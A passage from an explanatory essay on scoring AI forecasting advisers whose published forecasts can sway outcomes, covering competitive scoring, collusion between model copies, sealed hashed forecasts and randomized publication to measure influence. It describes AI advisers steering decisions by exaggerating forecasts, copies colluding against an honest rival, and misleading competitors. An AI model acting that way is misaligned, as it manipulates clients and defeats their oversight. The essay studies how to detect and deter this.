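Competition eliminates the incentive to steer when influence is weak (α below one half), which the ordinary Brier loss can't do. When influence is stronger, competition makes the effect on the outcome larger. At α = 0.8, an adviser scored alone would make a likely release nearly certain, while one scored against a rival would do best by nearly preventing it, only because 0% is further than 100% from the rival's 60%. The log score has the same threshold for small departures from b. Complete certainty is never the best report under the log score here, but at α = 0.8 the best report is still about 4%.

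Publishing the average of the two forecasts reduces the danger, as in a prediction market. Each adviser's influence falls to α/2, which can't exceed one half, so an adviser never gains by exaggerating if the other reports honestly.

Another solution is to let the rival read the published forecast before privately giving its own. The rival has no influence, so its best report is the true chance, f(p). The public adviser's expected advantage is then

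−(p − f(p))²,

which is zero for a correct forecast and negative for any other. This holds for every reaction function, not just straight lines. It gives the client the squared-gap penalty of Boeken and colleagues without needing repeated outcomes, but only if the hidden rival understands how readers will react. Like that penalty, it leaves the choice among several correct forecasts open.

### What current tournaments reward

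Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a "Peer score" that is almost identical to Hudson's formula. The score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so the scores on each question add up to zero. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus ranked 173 bots by their total Peer scores. Its leaderboard of AI models also uses head-to-head differences in log scores.

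ForecastBench adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the difficulty of a question taken from a prediction market is the market's own Brier score, so a forecaster is in effect competing with the market price.

These contests ask mostly unconditional questions, so the straight-line calculation fits them better than Hudson's theorem does. Tournament forecasts have almost no influence, which keeps the contests on the safe side of the threshold. A company that used the same relative scores to rank advisers with millions of readers would not have that protection.

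Relative scores also cause problems unrelated to influence over events. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that a forecaster can gain by withholding information from rivals, misleading them, or entering bad forecasts from fake accounts. They cite a 2017 poll by an obscure pollster, Delphi Analytica, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator's reelection fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. One political scientist suspected that the pollsters mainly wanted to make mischief, but also partly wanted to move the market. An AI adviser that publishes its reasoning along with its forecast could similarly mislead competitors.

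Prizes can distort forecasts further. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfectly informed forecaster in a five-question tournament with about 30 other players. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it forecast honestly and 17.3% when it distorted two forecasts. The incentive to distort any one forecast was much weaker in tournaments of about ten questions or more. Metaculus now divides prize money among forecasters with positive total scores, in proportion to the square of each score, and considers this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

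### Rivals who know different things

Hudson's theorem assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. If they don't, an adviser can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose the committee averages the forecasts of two advisers, and one of them knows nothing and gives every policy 50%. That adviser's Brier loss is always 0.25, so subtracting it doesn't change the other's incentives. If the informed adviser is honest, the committee adopts the audits and the adviser expects an advantage of zero. If it instead reports 20% for the audits and 25% for the code, the averages are 35% and 37.5%. The committee then adopts the code, and the adviser expects an advantage of 0.0625.

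An adviser gains most when the committee adopts the policy that its rivals misjudge most. Competition between unequally informed advisers therefore leads them to prefer policies that their rivals don't understand instead of predictable ones. Hudson leaves this problem for future work. The experiment with slightly different forecasts is mildly reassuring, but one network produced those forecasts from the same information.

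Adding more bots to a team doesn't necessarily improve its forecasts. In Wilson's summer 2026 comparison, a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best and trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question.

Letting advisers decide how much to stake could discourage the uninformed ones. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose paying a language model

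w × (s − t − cw),

where w is its stake, s its own score, t a benchmark based only on the other models, and c a positive constant. The best stake is the model's expected advantage, s − t, divided by 2c, so a model that expects to do worse than the others stakes nothing. An older wagering rule guarantees honesty only if forecasters wouldn't change their minds on seeing one another's reports, and this one doesn't need that assumption. Luo and colleagues combined the models' answers in proportion to their stakes. On exam and forecasting questions, the results were about as accurate as those of methods that learn the weights centrally.

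The guarantee still assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome. If a client published the combined forecast, the model expecting the largest advantage would get the most influence over it. That could push a single model's influence above one half, where the model starts to benefit from exaggerating.

### Copies and collusion

Running two copies of one model is an easy way to give rivals the same information, but copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly give the audits only a 20% chance, the committee adopts the code, both score zero, and the scoring gives neither an incentive to correct the other.

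Copies may also choose their answers together. If an adviser expects its copy to match any answer it gives, it expects a score of zero regardless of what it says. Neither steering nor honesty then improves its expected score, so even a slight preference for one policy could decide its advice. Training against a copy avoids this only if the adviser learns to treat the copy's answer as fixed.

Separate advisers can collude too. Chun and Shachter prove that a group of forecasters who disagree can always raise their combined score by coordinating their reports, as long as someone outside the group is left to take the loss. Suppose one adviser believes a bill has a 20% chance of passing and another believes 80%. If both report 50%, the client doesn't learn that they disagree, and their combined Brier loss is 0.50 instead of 0.68, whether or not the bill passes. In a contest with a third adviser,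 the two gain 0.09 between them and the third loses the same amount.

Collusion can also undo the protection that publishing an average gives. Suppose a client publishes the average of five advisers' forecasts of the model release, with an influence of α = 0.8. Each adviser's share is 0.16, far too little for them to gain by exaggerating. But if four of the five are copies that act together, their joint influence is 0.64. They would score best against the honest fifth adviser by all announcing 0%, which cuts the chance of a release from 60% to about 22%.

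## Keeping a track record that accounts for influence

A client who hires an AI adviser usually can't change how its developer trained it, and may not be able to hire rivals to compete with it. The client can still insist on a track record that separates foresight from influence, which an ordinary record mixes together. Such a record needs some forecasts that stayed hidden, some that people read, and a fair comparison between the two.

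### Grading questions before the forecast

Some questions don't need this treatment because no forecast could change the answer. Before the adviser gives a forecast, the client should write down how much it could change the outcome. That depends on who will read the forecast, what those readers control and how long they have to act.

The safest questions are about benchmark scores that a lab has measured but not yet published, because no reader of the forecast can change them. "Did the model score above 80% in last week's run?" has a fixed answer, but the lab can still affect the answer to "Will the lab announce a score above 80%?" After reading a confident forecast, it could run the test again with more computing power or withhold a disappointing result.

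A few executives can still hurry or delay the release of a finished model next week. A question about whether the model will be released by a given deadline should get a high grade for influence if those executives or their rivals read the adviser's forecasts, especially if the deadline is close to the planned date. The grade should be low if the only readers are a few hundred hobbyists.

A forecast of a floor vote next quarter can affect the outcome in many ways. Lobbyists and donors have three months to react, and party leaders can postpone the vote or amend the bill. No single reader controls the outcome, and most of these effects are probably weak, so the grade depends mainly on how many politically active readers the adviser has.

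The Covid-19 study mentioned earlier shows how the grade can differ between questions on the same subject. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) collected forecasts of weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead from 13 teams in late 2020. The main evaluation used only forecasts one and two weeks ahead, because new health measures could soon change the number of cases. Deaths lag behind infections, so the researchers had originally considered them predictable up to four weeks ahead, whatever governments did.

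The results fit this reasoning. Several models beat a simple "same as last week" forecast of deaths three or even four weeks ahead, but almost none beat it meaningfully for cases beyond one or two weeks. The study did not test whether the forecasts changed any health measures.

Anyone keeping a track record of AI forecasts should compare each forecast's horizon with the time a reader would need to change the outcome. Three months is a short horizon for the capacity of a nearly complete data center, but a week is a long one for the release of a finished model.

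Someone other than the adviser's developer should assign the grades, before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise the developer could excuse any failure by calling the forecast self-defeating. Bracher and colleagues deposited their evaluation plan in a public registry four days before the first forecasts.

Scoring only the questions graded low for influence would keep the forecasts' effects out of the record, but it wouldn't show how accurate the forecasts are on questions that people could influence. To measure that, the client also needs to hide some of those forecasts so that they don't affect the outcomes.

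### Sealing a forecast

A sealed forecast is recorded with a timestamp and shown to nobody who could affect the outcome until the question resolves. The client needs assurance that nobody altered it in the meantime, which a *hash function* can provide. It turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing even one digit in the file produces a different string. Nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same string, so the adviser can publish the string when making the forecast and release the file after the question resolves.

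Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a working system of this kind for AI forecasters. Each round has about seven yes/no questions from the betting site Polymarket. A forecaster combines its probabilities with a long random number, called a salt, and records the hash of both on a public blockchain before a deadline. After the deadline it reveals the probabilities and the salt, and a program checks that they produce the same hash. (The paper's results come from a simulation, so they illustrate the method and don't measure any real model's skill.)

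The salt is essential because without it, anyone could hash every possible forecast on a single question, from 0% to 100%, and see which one matched.

Foresight Arena's commitments prevent forecasters from copying one another or changing their answers later, but forecasters reveal their probabilities after the commitment deadline, which can be well before the event, so the forecasts can still influence the outcome. An adviser's sealed forecasts must stay hidden until the question resolves.

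A hash also doesn't show who else has seen the forecast. An employee who reads a sealed forecast of a successful funding round could buy shares in the lab's suppliers or call a client. If the developer is an AI lab, its executives could read a forecast about a rival and change their own launch date. A credible seal therefore also needs a system that automatically stores the forecasts and records everyone who opens them.

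A developer can also cheat by making many commitments and revealing only the best. Suppose it runs ten advisers that guess at random on 20 even-odds questions. Each has about a 6% chance of guessing right at least 14 times, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 45%. Permanent public records don't prevent this if the developer can register several advisers under different names.

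An earlier experiment at ETH Zurich tried to rule out this kind of selection. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) forecast when price bubbles would end. They published hashes of three forecasts in November 2009 and of a fourth in December, and announced in advance when they would reveal the forecasts. They promised to reveal every one, successful or not, and said they had no other outlet for similar forecasts. They kept the forecasts secret partly to avoid "potential issues of liability, ethics and speculation".

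When the researchers opened the documents in May 2010, they judged that Brazil's share index and gold had changed course within the forecast periods. A bond index had changed course just before the forecast, and cotton had not clearly changed at all. But the researchers had not decided in advance what would count as success. For the third round, which covered 27 assets under one hash, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) later graded the forecasts on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". Sealing a forecast doesn't prevent people from choosing how to score it afterward, so an adviser should commit to the scoring rule and the exact wording of the question at the same time as the forecast.

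### The Federal Reserve's partial seal

For decades, the US Federal Reserve has delayed publishing its research staff's forecasts. The staff forecast growth, inflation and unemployment before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, using an assumption about monetary policy. By rule, the Fed releases these forecasts only after five years, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*. The published files go back to 1966, so an institution can evidently withhold forecasts on a fixed schedule and still leave a long record for others to score.

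However, the seal doesn't cover the committee members, who read the forecasts and are best placed to change the outcome. If the staff forecast high inflation and the committee responds by raising interest rates, inflation may fall and the forecast will look wrong. The stated assumption about policy helps, because researchers can check whether the committee followed the assumed path. If an AI adviser hides a forecast from the public but shows it to a lab's executives, they can change the outcome in the same way, so the adviser shouldn't count that forecast as sealed.

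The Federal Reserve has also released sealed forecasts by accident. On June 29, 2015, it posted computer code on its website that included confidential staff forecasts, as it admitted in *Staff economic projections for the June 16-17, 2015, FOMC meeting inadvertently included* (2015). The files contained projections for unemployment, inflation and growth, and the interest rates the staff had assumed. The Lincoln Daily News reported that officials blamed procedural errors and discovered the mistake only in the week they announced it, more than three weeks after the posting. An adviser with hundreds of sealed forecasts should expect a few leaks, and its record should state how many occurred.

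### Publishing at random

Sealed forecasts show how well the adviser predicts events that it hasn't influenced. To estimate its influence, the client also needs published forecasts on comparable questions. If the adviser chooses which ones to publish, it may choose the easy ones, so a random draw should decide, after the adviser has committed to its answers. (As discussed earlier, scoring only the hidden answers can also remove the reward for steering.)

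Suppose the adviser gives 100 events a 70% chance each. The draw seals 50 of the forecasts and publishes the other 50.

| | Forecasts | Events that happened | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0.250 |
| Published | 50 | 36 (72%) | 0.202 |

The estimated influence is 72 − 60 = 12 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/50 + 0.72 × 0.28/50) = 0.094,

or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 30 points, so the influence could be zero. If publication had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

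The published record alone would have looked excellent, since 72% of the events forecast at 70% happened. The sealed forecasts scored no better than always answering 50%. But with only 50 forecasts in each group, the client can't tell whether the published forecasts did better because they influenced events or because the adviser was unlucky with the sealed questions.

Converting the 12 points into a strength of influence, α, would also be a mistake. In the straight-line model, a baseline of 60% and a forecast of 70% differ by 10 points, so a shift of 12 points implies α = 1.2, but α can't exceed 1. The true effect may be smaller than 12 points, or publication may have drawn attention to the events regardless of the number. The baseline is also an estimate, and if it were close to 70%, the calculation would divide by almost zero. The shift in percentage points is easier to interpret.

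Small effects take far more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift from 60% to 72% at the usual 5% threshold, the client would need about 240 forecasts in each group. A shift from 60% to 63% would require more than 4,000 in each. The measured effects of human forecasts are mostly modest, so this method can usually rule out only strong influence.

The client must also compare published and unpublished forecasts that gave the same probability. Half of the funding rounds covered by adviser B, who forecasts by coin toss, succeed whether B publishes or not, so comparing overall success rates would show no influence. But publication raises the success rate from 50% to 90% for rounds given a 90% forecast, and lowers it from 50% to 10% for rounds given a 10% forecast. Self-fulfilling and self-defeating reactions can also cancel out, so the client should decide in advance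 to analyze different kinds of forecast separately, such as those about funding rounds and security warnings.

If a sealed forecast leaks, the client should still count it in the sealed group when estimating influence. The most interesting forecasts are probably the most likely to leak, so moving leaked forecasts to the other group would make the groups no longer random. Keeping them in the sealed group usually makes the estimated influence somewhat too small, but that error is easier to allow for.

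### When the sealed group gets advice anyway

The comparison assumes that sealing a forecast keeps it from affecting events, which is false if copies of the same model advise other people. Suppose a release has a 60% chance if no copy gives a forecast. Other companies' assistants tell their customers 70%, which raises the chance to 69%, and the adviser's own publication raises it to 70%. The experiment would correctly measure the effect of this publication as one percentage point, but the model's total effect is ten. The sealed forecasts would also look almost perfect, because the copies had already moved events towards them.

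Spillover can also inflate the estimate. If investors have a fixed sum to spend, a published forecast that raises one lab's chance of completing its funding round by 6 percentage points may lower another's by 6. If the second lab's forecast is sealed, the published and sealed groups differ by 12 points, twice the effect on the first lab.

As with erasure, the developer can fix this by hiding every copy's forecasts about an event together, but that leaves fewer independent observations. If the 100 forecasts concern only 20 events, with five questions on each, the draw has only 20 units to assign. If outcomes within an event have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example rises from about 9 points to 16. A client who can't arrange a shared draw should at least find out which model the adviser uses and who else is using it, and treat a forecast as published if it is widely available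 from copies.

### Reporting the results

A single accuracy score can't show all this, so the record should give the sealed score, the published score and the estimated influence separately. The table does this for the example above and for two of the advisers invented earlier, whose true values we know.

| Adviser | Sealed loss | Published loss | Shift caused by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.25 | 0.20 | +12 points (−6 to 30) |
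| B, when it announces 90% | 0.41 | 0.09 | +40 points |
| C, warning of data loss | 0.16 | 0.52 | −60 points |

The shift needs its own column because the two scores don't show which way the events moved. Only the last column shows that C's warnings prevented incidents.

Each figure also needs a margin of error and a count of separate events. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many forecasts it takes to show that an adviser predicts better than market prices do. If the adviser's forecasts typically differ from the market by 15 points, detecting an improvement of 0.02 in Brier loss takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting 0.01 takes about 1,400. About 50 sealed forecasts are enough to reliably detect only an improvement of about 0.05, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider rare.

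Those figures assume independent outcomes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a forecaster could guess the winner of a presidential election and base all its other political forecasts on that guess. If the election was a toss-up, the forecaster would have about an even chance of an outstanding record. Two hundred sealed forecasts that all depend on one election are much weaker evidence than two hundred unrelated ones.

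The record should also log who acted on which forecast. Before readers see a forecast, they write down what they plan to do without it, and afterwards they record what they did. For adviser C, an entry might show that the company planned to launch its coding agent on Monday, received the 80% warning and spent two weeks fixing the fault. The log should also list trades by the adviser's staff and anyone who opened a sealed forecast.

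A log can show how a forecast might have influenced the outcome. If the experiment suggests a shift of 12 points but nobody with any power over the events read the forecasts, chance is a more likely explanation than influence. The entries also help the client grade similar questions next time. But a log can't prove that a forecast caused a decision, because an investor who bought shares after reading one might have changed plans for other reasons. People may also leave out decisions that would embarrass them.

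### The cost of withholding forecasts

One objection to sealing forecasts is that people want forecasts they can use, and a sealed one helps nobody until it's too late. The Federal Reserve has faced the same complaint. Its former chair Ben Bernanke argued in *Improving Fed communications* (2025) that effective communication helps households and businesses understand the economic outlook and builds accountability. Under his proposal, as the economist Bill English summarized it in *Discussion of "Improving Fed Communication"* (2025), staff would prepare a new public document with a forecast and alternative scenarios.

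The Federal Reserve also waits five years to publish the link between each policymaker's economic forecasts and interest-rate projection. Money and Banking's *Warsh's communications dilemma* finds "no good reason for that lag", since the link would let outsiders see why each policymaker expects a particular rate. But in June 2026 the new chair, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection and began a review of the bank's communications, as Saphir (2026) reports in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*.

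Testing the adviser on past events may be easier, since nobody could have acted on those forecasts either, but Paleka and colleagues show how easily the answers leak into such tests. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 favored results about US politics, probably because the search engine had learned what happened on that date in 2021. One set of past questions asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Because the set contained only questions that had already resolved, and 2036 was still years away, the answer had to be yes. Paleka and colleagues call forecasting unresolved questions and waiting for the outcomes the "gold standard", though it can take months or years.

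The better reply to the objection is that only some forecasts need sealing. Forecasts of outcomes that nobody can influence can all be published without distorting the track record. For the rest, the client can seal a minority. Sealing 20 of the 100 forecasts in the example instead of 50 would raise the standard error from about 9 points to 12. An adviser with 250 similar forecasts could seal 50 and publish 200, which would lower the standard error to about 8 points. A forecast about a release date also needs to stay sealed only until the deadline passes, not for five years.

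This doesn't remove the drawback when a forecast could prevent serious harm. A client may reasonably exempt urgent security warnings from the draw, as long as it chooses the exempt categories before seeing the forecasts. The estimated influence then applies only to the questions in the draw. For the exempt warnings, the client has to rely on the log and conditional forecasts.
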